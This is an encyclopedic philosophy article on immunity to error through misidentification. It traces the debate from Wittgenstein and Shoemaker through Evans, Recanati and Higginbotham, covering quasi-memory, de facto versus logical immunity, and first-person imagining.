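# Immunity to error through misidentification in first-person imaginings

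## Mistakes about who, and the "I" judgements that exclude them (1958–1982)

Some judgements, especially some that people make about themselves using the word "I", are immune to error through misidentification. Such a judgement may be false, but not because the thinker has found out that something has a property and is wrong only about which thing has it. In the stock example, a woman feels a toothache and judges "I have a toothache". She cannot have detected a real toothache and mistaken somebody else's for her own. If she judges "I am bleeding" because she sees blood on a hand in a rugby scrum, she can be wrong about who is bleeding, because the hand may be another player's.

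The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, published in 1958, and the name from Sydney Shoemaker's 1968 article "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness". Howell (2007), in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*, notes that it has since appeared in work on personal identity, introspection and indexical thought, the kind people express with words like "I", "here" and "now". It also matters for imagination, because it is not obvious whether someone who imagines drowning, in the first person, could be wrong about who is drowning in what she imagines. Most of the tools for answering that question come from simpler cases, such as pains, crossed legs and memories.

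### Wittgenstein's two uses of "I"

When a speaker uses "I" as object, in Wittgenstein's terms, she has to recognise a particular person, and recognition can fail. Wittgenstein remarks that in such uses the "possibility of an error has been provided for" (quoted in Salje 2016: *Immunity to error through misidentification, introspection and thought insertion*). In his example, a man in an accident feels a pain in his arm, sees a broken arm at his side and takes it for his own, when it is really his neighbour's.

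A speaker who uses "I" as subject does not have to recognise anyone. Wittgenstein thought it nonsensical to ask a man with toothache whether he was sure it was he who had the pain. Ismael's *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein adds that the man could no more mistake another person for himself here than he could moan by mistake because he had taken someone else for himself.

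Wittgenstein reportedly drew the drastic conclusion from this that the "I" in "I have toothache" does not stand for an owner of the toothache. Elizabeth Anscombe argued for something similar in "The First Person". As Ismael reconstructs the argument, a word can refer only by way of some representation that picks its object out, and any such representation might pick out the wrong thing or nothing. The "I" in "I have toothache" runs no such risk, so it does not refer.

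But "I" behaves like a referring word everywhere else. "I have a headache" and "I am Jenann Ismael" together entail that Jenann Ismael has a headache, and it is hard to see how a word that refers to nothing could support that inference. Shoemaker, and later the British philosopher Gareth Evans, held instead that "I" does refer, but that a speaker does not need to pick herself out by a description to use it.

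Shoemaker defined the error precisely in 1968. A statement "a is F" is open to error through misidentification, relative to the term "a", if a speaker could rightly take a certain thing to be F but go wrong in saying "a is F" only because he has confused that thing with the one "a" stands for. The word "only" excludes cases where the speaker is also wrong that the thing is F, since the mistake is then not purely about who or which.

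Two years later, in *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) withdrew the part of his earlier account that linked immunity to peculiarities of the first-person pronouns. If a man says "De Gaulle intends to remove France from NATO" and uses the name to refer to himself, his statement is also immune, even if he is wrong in thinking that his name is De Gaulle. Immunity depends on whether the speaker intends to refer to himself, whichever expression he uses.

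Salje concedes that immunity to error through misidentification is of no great interest in itself. Philosophers care about it because if a way of knowing about oneself leaves no room for misidentifying oneself, then presumably it involves no identification at all. That is, the person does not come across someone in the world and work out that it is her.

### The running man, the lottery and the skunk

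In *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (2012), the philosopher François Recanati gives a definition that covers more cases than Shoemaker's. On his definition, a thinker commits the error when she judges that a is F because she has grounds for believing that something is F and wrongly believes that a is such a thing. He then divides the error into types according to the kind of grounds she has.

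Usually the grounds are singular, meaning they concern a particular object. Suppose you see a man running and believe he is in a hurry. You mistake him for Tom, and so judge that Tom is in a hurry. Your grounds concern the man you saw, who is not Tom. Recanati calls this ETM-S, for error through misidentification on singular grounds.

Error through misidentification can also rest on general grounds (ETM-G), which support the claim that something or other is F without singling anything out. For example, you might know that someone will win the lottery and that the winner will go to Tahiti. If you wrongly believe that your friend will win, you will conclude that your friend is going to Tahiti. Before you formed that belief, you had no reason to think that any particular person was going.

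Shoemaker had defined this kind of error more narrowly. Suppose that Jones says "You are a fool", and a bystander wrongly thinks that Jones is speaking to him and later says "I remember Jones calling me a fool". The bystander knows that Jones called someone a fool, but he has not confused himself with a particular person whom he knows Jones called a fool. Shoemaker therefore does not count this as error through misidentification, though it seems to qualify on Recanati's broader definition.

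James Pryor's skunk example has caused most of the trouble over classification. A man smells a skunk in his garden and concludes that there is one nearby. He then sees a small animal and takes it for the skunk, but the skunk is hiding in the bushes. Pryor holds that this mistake involves no false identity between two animals, because the man started from a purely general thought, about no animal in particular. Recanati replies that the man's grounds were singular from the start, since they came from one particular skunk. Annalisa Coliva finds a hidden identity anyway, namely "that animal is the thing responsible for the smell".

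The singular case shows most clearly how the error arises. The judgement's grounds include a belief of the form "a is b", called the identity premise, and if that belief is false, the judgement goes wrong. Recanati defines a judgement "a is F" as immune just in case its immediate grounds do not include an identity premise "a = b".

### The same words on different grounds

His main example uses one sentence, "My legs are crossed", which a man can reach in two ways. In the first version he is looking into a mirror, and his reasoning, written out, goes like this:

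1. That man's legs are crossed. (He sees this in the mirror.)
2. That man is me. (The identity premise.)
3. So my legs are crossed.

Line 2 may be false. The man may be looking at someone else who is sitting at the right angle, in which case he is right that somebody's legs are crossed but wrong that they are his. Immunity is not limited to thoughts about oneself, since Line 1 is immune with respect to "that man". He learns that someone's legs are crossed by looking at that very man, so he cannot sensibly wonder whether the man he is looking at is the one whose legs are crossed.

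Now let him shut his eyes and go by proprioception, the sense that tells people how their own limbs are placed:

1. An experience of crossed legs, felt from the inside.
2. So my legs are crossed.

When a man judges that his legs are crossed only because he feels them crossed, his reasoning has no place for an identity premise such as "That person is me". If he sees the legs in a mirror, he can sensibly ask, "Someone's legs are crossed, but is it me?", but with only the feeling to go on, he would not know what he was asking.

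The conclusion is worded identically in the two cases, so the immunity must belong to a judgement made on certain grounds rather than to the sentence. Ismael points out that Shoemaker's definition needs this supplement, because almost any judgement that is immune on one kind of ground is open to error on another. A woman who feels a headache cannot have misidentified the sufferer, but if she concludes that she has a headache from a scan of a brain during a migraine, she can be wrong about who has it, since the scan may be of somebody else's head.

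A single sentence can contain one first-person term that is immune to this error and another that is not. Suppose the man at the mirror says "I see that my legs are crossed". Recanati observes that the judgement is immune with respect to "I", because there is no question who is seeing, but open to error with respect to "my", because the legs may be another man's.

A judgement inferred from an immune judgement is also immune, provided the inference doesn't rely on an identity premise. Someone who feels a headache may conclude that she will not be able to concentrate. She has inferred this rather than felt it, but she is still thinking about herself and has used no identity premise, so the conclusion inherits the immunity of the judgement about the headache. If she concludes instead that Jenann Ismael has a headache, she needs the premise that she is Jenann Ismael, which an amnesiac could be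 wrong about.

These judgements can still be false. A man whose legs have gone numb under a table may feel them as crossed when they lie side by side. But he has not found out that someone's legs are crossed and mistaken that person for himself. If he gives up the claim that his own legs are crossed, he has no grounds left for thinking that anyone's are.

Immunity does not exclude the converse mistake either. Salje borrows Frédérique de Vignemont's distinction between false positives, in which people ascribe to themselves a property that belongs to someone else, and false negatives, in which they fail to ascribe to themselves a property that is their own. Some patients with schizophrenia report thoughts in their minds that they insist are another person's. In a report that Salje quotes, one patient attributed his to "this chap, Chris". Such patients seem not to know who is thinking, but their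 mistake is a false negative, and the claim of immunity concerns only false positives. Nobody finds a thought by introspection, claims it as her own, and turns out to have been introspecting someone else's.

### Quasi-memory and de facto immunity

Pain and felt posture concern the present, but memory at first seems to support similar judgements about the past. Shoemaker compares a man's statements from memory that "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached" and that "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The first can be wrong even if his memory is perfect, because the person who shouted may have been someone who looked and sounded like John. The second cannot be wrong in that way. He may misremember the whole incident, but if he remembers the shouting fully and accurately, he cannot be mistaken in thinking that he was the one who shouted.

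Here too the grounds matter. If he says "I blushed" because he remembers seeing a blushing face in a mirror, the face may have been his twin's. Shoemaker's rule is that memory preserves whatever immunity the judgement would have had at the time. A person who could not have been wrong about who was shouting when it happened cannot be wrong about it later, provided the memory is accurate. (Memories in which people see themselves from an onlooker's viewpoint are a harder case, and philosophers disagree about them.)

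Shoemaker traces this feature of memory to what he calls the previous awareness condition, which says that to remember an event, a person must have been aware of it himself when it happened. To ask what would follow if that condition were weaker, he defines quasi-memory as knowledge of the past that is just like memory, except that the past awareness behind it may have been anyone's. All remembering is quasi-remembering. The converse holds in the actual world, but in another world a person might quasi-remember an event that only someone else had been aware of.

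In such a world a man might quasi-remember an action from the inside, as the person who did it would remember it, although someone else did it. If he concluded "I did that", he would be wrong about who did it, even if his quasi-memory were fully accurate and complete. The same could happen with a past pain, thought or decision. He might also quasi-remember his own action from the outside, as someone who had watched him would remember it. So, Shoemaker argues, first-person memory claims are immune only because remembering something requires having been aware of it oneself at the time.

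Shoemaker shows that much else would be lost with it. A person who remembers an explosion in New York need not worry that the universe contains an exact duplicate of the city, because he knows that he has never been to one. With quasi-memory he would lose that reassurance, since the awareness might have come from someone who had. He could not safely say "New York", "here" or "I". His quasi-memories could support only general claims that at some time an event of a certain kind happened to an object of a certain kind. Shoemaker draws this conclusion for a version in which a quasi-memory need only match someone's past awareness. If that awareness must also have caused the quasi-memory, the person would get some information about where things happened.

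The causal version is also easier to picture. Morgan (2024), in *Memory without identity*, gives an example in which surgeons take the part of someone else's brain that holds her vivid memory of meeting a dog and graft it into mine. I now seem to remember meeting the dog, and I judge "I met a dog", but I never did. According to Shoemaker, I have misidentified the person who met the dog as myself.

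In the bodily counterpart, cross-wiring, surgeons connect the nerves of another man's legs to my brain, so that I feel his posture as if it were my own. When he crosses his legs, I judge that mine are crossed. Morgan reports that the philosophers who side with Shoemaker on memory, including Coliva, Crispin Wright and Manuel García-Carpintero, generally think similar thought experiments show the same thing about people's special ways of knowing their own bodies. They do not think so about pain. If a wire from another man's tooth makes me hurt, I am in pain, whatever he feels.

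Immunity that fails in cases like these is only de facto. It depends on contingent facts about the world or the thinker, such as that nobody performs such grafts and that nerves run to the brain of the person whose legs they are in. A judgement of this kind is open to error through misidentification, but the errors occur only in situations very unlike ours. Morgan compares calling such a judgement de facto immune to saying that the Moon is de facto immune from the spread of Covid, which does not mean that the Moon is immune. Philosophers contrast de facto immunity with "logical" immunity, which has no exceptions, however remote.

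If the cross-wiring argument works, the judgement "My legs are crossed" is less open to misidentification when based on feeling than when based on a mirror, but still more open to it than "I am in pain". Recanati, who traces immunity to the type of experience rather than to what the experience represents, holds that bodily feeling carries information only about the person who has it. A defender of the cross-wiring argument will say that this is only a contingent fact about how human beings are built.

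### Evans's reply, and the dispute since

Evans rejected Shoemaker's verdict on memory in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* puts it, a thought "a is F" is identification-dependent if the thinker's knowledge of it can be seen as the result of knowing two other things, "b is F" and "a = b". Otherwise it is identification-free and therefore immune. So whether "I was on a ship", judged from memory, is immune depends on whether it rests on a belief such as "I am the person from whose past this memory comes".

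Evans thought that it plainly does not. People do not reason through any such belief to reach the judgement, and if asked how they knew, they would not mention it but would say that they remember. The memory also gives them nothing to fall back on. If a man learns that he was never on a ship, he might retreat to "Well, someone was", which Evans called a shot in the dark. In the mirror case the retreat is sensible, since the man can still see a pair of crossed legs.

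Coliva, Wright and others have tried to accommodate both sides. They accept that the identity is not among the thinker's grounds, but call it a background presupposition, which the judgement depends on even though the thinker never used it. Wright gives the example of a man who looks out of the window and judges that there is a jay in the crab apple tree. He does not reason from the premise that his eyesight is working, but if he came to doubt his eyesight he would have to give up the judgement. In the same way, they say, a man who came to doubt that his memory derived from his own past would have to give up "I was on a ship". On this view, memory judgements would be vulnerable to error through misidentification after all.

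Morgan, who defends Evans, thinks that this test proves far too much. You would have to withdraw any judgement of the form "a is F" if someone cast doubt on whether a is the thing whose being F led you to make it. By the same reasoning, every such judgement would depend on an identity, including "I am in pain", and nobody in the debate wants that result.

He also offers an explanation of why the test gives the wrong result. If a man is told that he is not the person from whose past his memory derives, he is also told, in effect, that there is such a person. He may then conclude that this person was on a ship, but he is relying partly on what he has just heard, so his conclusion doesn't show what his original judgement was based on.

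Pryor's skunk example suggests another argument for Shoemaker's side. Perhaps the man with the grafted memory knows that someone met a dog and is wrong only about who, just as the man in the garden knows from the smell that there is a skunk. Morgan had earlier replied that nobody can derive knowledge from a falsehood, so if "I met a dog" is false, the memory cannot give the man knowledge that someone met a dog. Aidan McGlynn objected with a case from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 67 people in a room when there are actually 66, and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He seems to know this even though his count is wrong.

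Morgan now argues by comparing the graft case with another thought experiment. Someone feels an itch, mistakes it for a pain and judges "I am in pain". Another person's pain causes the itch; in Joel Smith's version, she presses a button whenever she is in pain. Her pain is real and led to the judgement, but hardly anyone would say that the person with the itch has misidentified himself. Morgan claims that any definition loose enough to count the memory judgement in the graft case as a misidentification will also count this introspective judgement as one. He concludes that memory judgements are immune without exception, just like judgements about present pain.

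García-Carpintero has argued against both halves of this position. In *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (2018), he argued that Evans's simple account of immunity is inadequate and that a better one must start from the nature of thoughts about oneself as oneself. In *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification* (2024), he addresses new arguments prompted by two decades of memory research and defends Shoemaker's view that judgements from personal memory are immune only de facto.

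Morgan's objection to the background-presupposition test seems right, since a test that finds a hidden identity behind every judgement can't distinguish between them. His comparison with the itch is less convincing. A person can't learn what someone else feels from their own itch, whereas the grafted memory may record the dog's size, shape and smell exactly. Because it is a good record of someone else's past, it is tempting to say that only the "I" in "I met a dog" is wrong. Evans's side can answer that a good record is not yet a reason, and that the man has no right to rely on it once he learns that the past was not his. The dispute probably depends on whether a state can be accurate about someone else's experience without giving its owner any knowledge of that experience.

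## First-person imagining from Williams to Higginbotham (1966–2003)

The person who feels a pain is also the person in pain, but the experience a person imagines may be his own, somebody else's, or nobody's. Philosophers had to distinguish the person imagining from the person whose experience is imagined before they could ask whether a man who imagines drowning might be wrong about who is drowning.

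Bernard Williams gave the example of a man who imagines being Napoleon in a 1966 lecture, "Imagination and the Self". This seems easy, but if the man is imagining that he himself is identical with Napoleon, he is apparently imagining something impossible, because they are two different people.

The philosopher J. David Velleman avoids the impossibility by describing what he would actually imagine: the landscape at Austerlitz as Napoleon saw it, the noise of the battle as Napoleon heard it and the nap of the tunic under Napoleon's hand. Napoleon is not in the mental picture, since he is the one looking, but he is part of what Velleman imagines, which is Austerlitz as Napoleon experienced it. Velleman is neither in the picture nor part of what he imagines, so he is not imagining that David Velleman is Napoleon.

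D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Vendler's Puzzle about Imagination*, reach a similar result from the meaning of the verb "imagine". On their account, to imagine being Napoleon is to imagine what it is like to be Napoleon, which is not impossible. Philosophers still disagree about whether "I am Napoleon" is part of what the man imagines. But knowing who is imagining is clearly not enough to tell you whose experience he is imagining.

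### Swimming, from the water and from the cliff

In 1979 Zeno Vendler described standing with a friend on a cliff above a rough, cold sea with some swimmers in it. If the friend says "Just imagine swimming in that water", Vendler shivers as he imagines the cold, the taste of salt and the pull of the current. If the friend says "Just imagine yourself swimming in that water", Vendler can do the same, but he can also picture his own "scrawny body bobbing up and down" in the foam. He doesn't need to leave the cliff, even in imagination, to picture that. When he imagines being in the water, he may look up and see the cliff, but he can't see himself from it.

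Vendler called these subjective and objective imagining. Many later writers use the terms imagining "from the inside" and "from the outside". *Remembering From the Outside* quotes Vendler's definition of subjective imagining as representing the experiences he would have if he were in a certain situation.

The two imaginings differ in how they involve the imaginer. When Vendler imagines the cold and the current, he is involved only implicitly, as whoever feels the cold, and is not one of the things in the scene. When he pictures the body in the foam, the scene contains a man who is Vendler.

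This is close to the difference between feeling that your legs are crossed and seeing crossed legs in a mirror. If Vendler pictures a figure in the waves, he has something to identify as himself, so there is at least room for an identity premise ("that swimmer is me"). If he only imagines the cold, he has nothing to identify. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a man finds the legs in the mirror but makes up the swimmer, and it is not clear that he could be wrong about whom he has made up.

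Vendler explained the contrast by saying that "imagine yourself swimming" can be short for "imagine seeing yourself swimming". He pointed to instructions such as "Imagine the battlefield from above", where "from above" seems to modify an unstated verb of seeing. On this view an objective imagining contains a subjective one, because to picture yourself in the waves is to imagine the experience of someone watching you.

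D'Ambrosio and Stoljar give counterexamples in both directions. I can imagine myself swimming with nobody watching, so imagining a view of myself is not necessary. Imagining that I see something is not enough either, since I might imagine myself seeing the *Mona Lisa* by picturing the awe on my own face, without visualising the painting. They propose instead that imagining something from the inside is imagining what it feels like, and imagining it from the outside is imagining what it looks like. Their examples seem to defeat Vendler's paraphrase but not the contrast between inside and outside, which their own proposal keeps.

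The person imagined from the inside, however, need not be the imaginer. Dilip Ninan discusses the report "I imagined that I was Brigitte Bardot and that I kissed me", which he adapts from the linguist George Lakoff. In a single imagining, the speaker imagines the kiss from the inside as Bardot and imagines himself from the outside as the person she kisses. Bardot therefore occupies the implicit position that Vendler seemed to reserve for the imaginer, who is instead the figure in the scene.

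### Lewis's properties and centred worlds

Also in 1979, David Lewis published "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se", which gave philosophers a way to describe a thought that concerns its thinker without having the thinker in its content. Lewis argued against a standard account of belief that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka. On that account, a person believes a proposition if it is true in every possible world (complete way that things might be) that her information does not rule out.

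Fiorin and Delfitto (2014), in *Control, Attitudes de se and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, explain why Hintikka's account goes wrong for beliefs about oneself. Suppose Jim believes that he himself won the lottery. On Hintikka's account, this means only that Jim won in every world compatible with what he believes. But that could be true even if Jim did not realize that the winner he was thinking of was himself.

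John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens illustrates the gap. Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the library. However many such facts he learns, he still won't know that he is Lingens. He could know which possible world is actual without knowing which person in it he is.

Lewis's solution was to make the object of belief a property, which the believer ascribes to himself. On this view, Lingens is ignorant because he has not ascribed to himself the property of being Lingens, not because there is some proposition about the world that he doesn't know.

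The same idea can be put in terms of centred worlds, which are pairs (w, x) of a possible world w and a marked individual x in it. A property then amounts to the set of pairs in which x has the property in w. For Lingens in the library, (w, Lingens) and (w, the man at the next desk) are different possibilities, even though the world is the same in both. He can't rule out the second from his reading, but he can if he recovers his memory.

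For "I am drowning" this gives the following:

- The content is the property of drowning, or equivalently the set of all pairs (w, x) such that x is drowning in w.
- A woman believes it if every centred world that her beliefs leave open belongs to that set.
- If another swimmer also believes "I am drowning", he believes something with the same content. Her belief is true if she is drowning, and his is true if he is.

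Now suppose she is watching a rescue camera and believes that the woman on the screen is drowning, without realising that the woman is herself. The content of her belief is then a different set, the pairs (w, x) such that, in w, the woman x sees on a screen is drowning. She could infer "I am drowning" from this only with the identity premise "I am that woman".

The proposal extends to imagining, since someone who imagines drowning has the same property in mind but does not take herself to have it. The proposal also suits Williams's example, because a man who imagines being Napoleon can have in mind just those centred worlds whose marked individual is Napoleon, and he himself need not appear in any of them. Recanati later combined Lewis's properties with Vendler's subjective imagining to argue that nobody can misidentify the self in such a case.

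However, an imagining can have a property as its content without being from the inside. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar point out that I can imagine what I myself look like in a hat, knowing that it is me, which is a de se imagining from the outside. I can also imagine how it feels for Bill to swim in that water, which is from the inside but does not seem to be de se. So anyone explaining immunity in imagining has to say whether it comes from the imagining being de se or from its being from the inside.

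### Higginbotham on the silent subject

James Higginbotham, a linguist and philosopher, approached the matter through grammar. In "Remembering, Imagining, and the First Person" (2003), he considered sentences like "Mary imagined drowning", which contain no word for the person who drowns. Many linguists hold that such sentences have an unpronounced subject, written PRO, so the structure here is "Mary imagined [PRO drowning]".

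Higginbotham claimed that this silent subject is always de se. The sentence is true only if Mary imagined drowning as herself. Imagining the drowning of someone who happens to be Mary is not enough. He also claimed that the silent subject is immune to error through misidentification relative to the subject of the main verb, meaning that Mary cannot be right that she is imagining somebody's drowning and wrong only in taking that person to be herself.

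One way to test this is to add a doubt. "Mary imagined drowning, but she isn't sure it was she who was drowning" seems contradictory. Adding the same doubt to "Mary imagined herself drowning" doesn't, according to Fiorin and Delfitto, who report the contrast for a pair of sentences about flying through space. Higginbotham (2004), in *What is Special About the First Person?*, gives the corresponding pair for memory. John may have remembered himself walking to school without realising that he was the one walking, but it is nonsense to say that he "remembered walking to school" without realising this.

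Another test uses an explicit identity premise. Suppose I remember someone saying that John should finish his thesis by July, and people assure me that I was the one who said it. I can then say that I remember *myself* saying it, but I still can't say that I remember *saying* it, because information about who spoke can't give me a memory from the inside.

Higginbotham also discussed an inference from Jerry Fodor. If only Churchill gave the speech, and Churchill remembers giving it, then only Churchill remembers giving the speech. It doesn't follow that only Churchill remembers himself giving the speech, because members of the audience may remember Churchill giving it.

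The contrast with a full clause is different again. Higginbotham observed that if my grandfather died before I was born, I can remember *that* he was called Rufus, but I can't remember his being called Rufus. In the first case I remember a fact, and in the second I would have to remember an event. So three reports that look like paraphrases of one another come apart:

- If I "imagine drowning", I imagine the experience of drowning from the inside, and I can't go on to wonder whether I was the one drowning.
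- If I "imagine myself drowning", I may do the same, or I may picture a figure in the water that I take to be me.
- If I "imagine that I am drowning", I imagine that something is the case, and I can do that in any number of ways. I may only be supposing it, in order to work out how long a lifeguard would take to reach me.

The wording of the last report does not even guarantee a de se thought. Higginbotham notes that a pronoun such as "I" inside a clause of this kind refers as it would on its own, so it always allows a reading on which the thinker has picked himself out in some other way. Fiorin and Delfitto are not quite consistent about the second report. They say that someone who imagines himself flying must be aware that the person he is imagining is himself, but in their own test sentence Mary is unsure of exactly that.

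The immunity of "imagine drowning" seems to come from its wording. "My legs are crossed" leaves open whether the speaker feels his legs or sees them in a mirror. But a woman who "remembers hearing trumpets" must remember the experience itself, so anyone who reports her memory in this form has already specified its basis. The immunity also doesn't depend on which verb follows "imagine". According to Fiorin and Delfitto, "John imagined being kissed by Mary" is just as immune as "John imagined being in love with Mary".

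They limit the immunity to whom a person remembers or imagines, so it doesn't guarantee that the remembered event really happened to her. Someone with a false memory of saying something can't have misidentified the speaker *in her memory*, even if somebody else said it.

Higginbotham's explanation treats an episode of imagining as an event, e, that the verb describes. Slightly simplified, his analysis of "Mary imagined drowning" is:

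∃e imagine(e, Mary, ^[drowning(e′, subject of e)])

In words, there was an event e in which Mary imagined a drowning, e′, whose victim was the subject of e. The caret marks what she imagined, so no drowning need have taken place. Mary is the subject of e, and Higginbotham thinks she cannot have picked out the wrong person, because the victim comes into her thought only as the subject of that very episode.

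He thinks "now" works in the same way. A man who feels ill can ask whether he has a cold or flu, but it would make no sense for him to ask whether it is really *now* that he has it. The time of his thought fixes the time of the cold, just as the subject of Mary's imagining fixes who drowns in it. He concludes that, in a sense, there is nothing special about the first person.

D'Ambrosio and Stoljar doubt that the silent subject under "imagine" is always de se. Someone who says "Imagine swimming in that water" may continue "One would be so cold", and then the subject seems to mean people in general. "Remember" does not allow this reading, because people can remember swimming only if they swam. The example does seem to show that the subject under "imagine" is not always de se. But Higginbotham could restrict his claim to cases in which the silent subject refers back to the imaginer, the only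 cases in which the question of misidentifying oneself arises.

### Does the imaginer have to identify herself?

Fiorin and Delfitto accept Higginbotham's observation about these sentences but reject his explanation. On his analysis, Mary thinks of the drowner as the subject of this imagining. They object that this is a description, which picks somebody out by a property, and the case of Lingens in the library shows that you can know that somebody fits a description without knowing that you are that person. If Mary's thought depends on identifying the drowner in this way, Higginbotham has not explained why she can't identify the wrong person.

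Fiorin and Delfitto also pose a dilemma. Higginbotham holds that an event could not have had different participants, so if Mary is the subject of an event e, she is its subject in every possible world where e occurs. But then "the subject of e is drowning" is true in exactly the same worlds as "Mary is drowning", and an amnesiac could imagine that Mary is drowning without realising that she is Mary. Higginbotham could admit impossible worlds in which somebody else is the subject of e, but then, they argue, nothing guarantees that Mary takes the subject of e to be herself. He could also reply that two thoughts can differ even if they are true in all the same worlds. Fiorin and Delfitto set this reply aside because he did not spell it out, so their case against him is incomplete.

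Higginbotham thought it implausible that someone could imagine something without recognising that he was the one imagining it, since he would then have thoughts that didn't seem to be his own. Some patients with schizophrenia do attribute their own thoughts to other people, so this is less far-fetched than it sounds. But none of them makes the converse mistake of taking another person's imagining for her own.

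Capone (2013), in *Consequences of the Pragmatics of 'De Se'*, worries that if the analysis describes what John has in mind when he remembers walking in Oxford, then John must think of himself as the agent of a remembering, which takes grammatical expertise that most people never acquire. Capone also reports an objection from Neil Feit about a man who believes that God is thinking the same thought as he is. This man does not believe that the thought has only one thinker, so he can hardly be thinking about "the thinker of this thought", yet he can still think about himself. Capone replies that in a sentence like "John remembers walking in Oxford" the grammar already links the silent subject to John, so it doesn't matter whether God is thinking the same thought. He agrees, though, that the analysis must be supplemented with a specifically first-person way of thinking, which he calls EGO and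 which he thinks hearers supply from context.

Williams's example is a problem here too. If "imagine being Napoleon" works like "imagine drowning", then the man imagines that the subject of his own imagining is Napoleon. This brings back the apparent impossibility that Velleman removed by leaving the imaginer out.

Fiorin and Delfitto propose keeping most of Higginbotham's analysis but changing what "the subject of e" stands for. They borrow the idea of a minimal self from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who defines it as a consciousness of oneself as the immediate subject of an experience, with no extension in time. They illustrate this with a woman who wakes after a long period of unconsciousness. For a few seconds she has no idea who she is and feels only an intense nausea. She can think "I feel nausea" without identifying any person with a name, a body or a past.

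On the amended view, the subject of an experience is a minimal self of this kind, and nobody thinks of her own minimal self through a description. In "John remembers going to the movies", the grammar makes the self that remembers the same as the self that went. John can't have picked out the wrong person, because he hasn't picked out a person at all.

This meets Fiorin and Delfitto's own objection, but it fits imagining less well than remembering. They say that a minimal self exists only as long as its experience does. When Mary imagines drowning, no one is experiencing drowning, so there is no second self for hers to unite with. They could answer that the only experience involved is the imagining, but that would explain only why Mary can't be wrong about who is *imagining*. They also leave the question of how minimal selves relate to ordinary people for later work.

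### De facto and de iure immunity

Fiorin and Delfitto later returned to the subject with Anne Reboul in *Immunity to Error through Misidentification and (Direct and Indirect) Experience Reports*. They argue that perception can give a judgement only de facto immunity. They say logical immunity, which they call de iure, occurs only when someone reports an experience as such.

García-Carpintero and others count "That keyboard is black", said by someone looking at a keyboard, as immune. Delfitto and colleagues disagree, because research on vision suggests that people track objects without relying on the objects' properties. A man might notice something black in a changing scene, lose track of it and point at something else. He would then be right that something was black but wrong about which thing. If he knows that he is hallucinating and means only that it *feels* as if that keyboard is black,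 he can't make this mistake, because he is aware of the keyboard and its blackness in a single experience.

Delfitto and colleagues classify the felt position of one's legs as only de facto immune to error through misidentification. In one version of the rubber hand illusion, blindfolded people stroke a rubber hand and feel as if they are touching their own. Following de Vignemont, Delfitto and colleagues attribute this to the part of touch that informs us about outside objects, and they accept that purely inward bodily feeling is not subject to this error. But such feeling is reliable only because of the laws by which the brain forms perceptions, and under different laws people might well be mistaken about whose body they were feeling.

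In their view, "I have a toothache" is different because the experience comes with its experiencer, and the speaker has not perceived a sufferer whom he could confuse with someone else. They see a trace of this in Japanese, where speakers can use a plain verb of direct perception about themselves but not about others. To say that John sees a canary, a speaker has to add a marker showing that she is relying on other evidence, such as his behavior.

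Delfitto and colleagues do not discuss imagining, which is hard to fit into their scheme. A woman who says "I am imagining drowning" reports a present experience, so she has de iure immunity about who is doing the imagining. But she isn't having an experience of drowning, and she hasn't perceived anyone drown. If she also can't be wrong about who is drowning, as Higginbotham held, the explanation must lie in imagining itself.

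## Recanati's argument that the implicit self cannot be misidentified (2007–2009)

Perhaps Mary cannot be wrong about who is drowning because her imagining contains nobody she could be wrong about, which is roughly how Recanati would explain it. He set out the theory in his 2007 book *Perspectival Thought* and qualified it in two papers of 2009. The theory works best for perception, memory and bodily feeling, which always concern the person who has them. Imagination is harder to explain because people can imagine being somebody else.

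Recanati's examples of first-person imagining are Vendler's swimmer, receiving the Nobel Prize and being Napoleon at Waterloo. The sentence "I am drowning" appears in neither of the 2009 papers.

### Mode, content and the weather

In *Le soi implicite*, Recanati (2009) distinguishes the content of a mental state from its mode. A man may believe that the Tour de France stops in the small French town of Cajarc, or he may want it to. The two states have the same content but different modes, belief and desire. Recanati adds that the mode of a perception or a memory also determines which part of reality its content has to match.

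Recanati compares this with thoughts about the weather. A man who looks out of his window and thinks "It is raining" is right only if it is raining where he is, yet he need not think about any place. The content of his thought is just rain, and the place matters only because it has to be raining there for the thought to be true. Philosophers call the place the thought's circumstance of evaluation. In a term Recanati takes from John Perry, the thought "concerns" the place without representing it.

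Suppose the man then concludes that it is raining in Cajarc. This conclusion also depends on the belief "This place is Cajarc", which may be false, since he may have stopped in the wrong town. He would then be right that it is raining but wrong about where. However, he can't be justified in thinking "It is raining" without being justified in thinking that it is raining where he is, because the same raindrops justify both.

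Thoughts can leave out the time as well as the place. "Michael Jackson died last year" is true if thought in 2010 and false if thought in 2007. Recanati calls the contents of such thoughts relativised propositions. They include Lewis's properties, which are true of some people and false of others.

Recanati treats perception in the same way. Suppose he sees a tall bald man kneel in front of a little girl. For this to be a true perception, this must be happening in front of Recanati, not just somewhere, and the man's kneeling must cause the experience. If Recanati were blind and hallucinated the scene while, by coincidence, it took place in front of him, he would not be seeing it.

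The American philosopher John Searle includes this causal requirement in the content of a visual experience, so that the experience partly represents itself as caused by the scene. Recanati thinks the content is only the man and the girl, and that the experience must have the right cause because of its mode, which is perception. If the perceiver later remembers the scene, the content can stay the same, but it must now match a past situation that he himself perceived. He doesn't have to appear in the scene in either case.

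### From the missing place to the missing person

The argument for immunity applies the same idea to the thinker. It is easiest to follow for the man who feels, with his eyes shut, that his legs are crossed:

1. The man's experience has a content and a mode, and the mode is proprioception.
2. The mode settles whose body the content has to match. Nobody can feel another person's legs from the inside, so it must be the man's own body.
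3. The content therefore doesn't have to specify whose legs they are, just as "It is raining" doesn't have to specify a place. It is only the property of having one's legs crossed.
4. So the experience concerns the man without representing him.
5. A person can misidentify only what he represents.
6. So the man cannot misidentify the person whose legs are crossed.

Recanati supports the fifth step with another mirror example. A man sees someone in a mirror wearing a hat. He may mistake that person for himself, just as he may mistake the hat for a funnel, because both are part of the scene and he can be wrong about anything in it. But as the one looking, he is not part of the scene, so he cannot make a similar mistake about who is looking.

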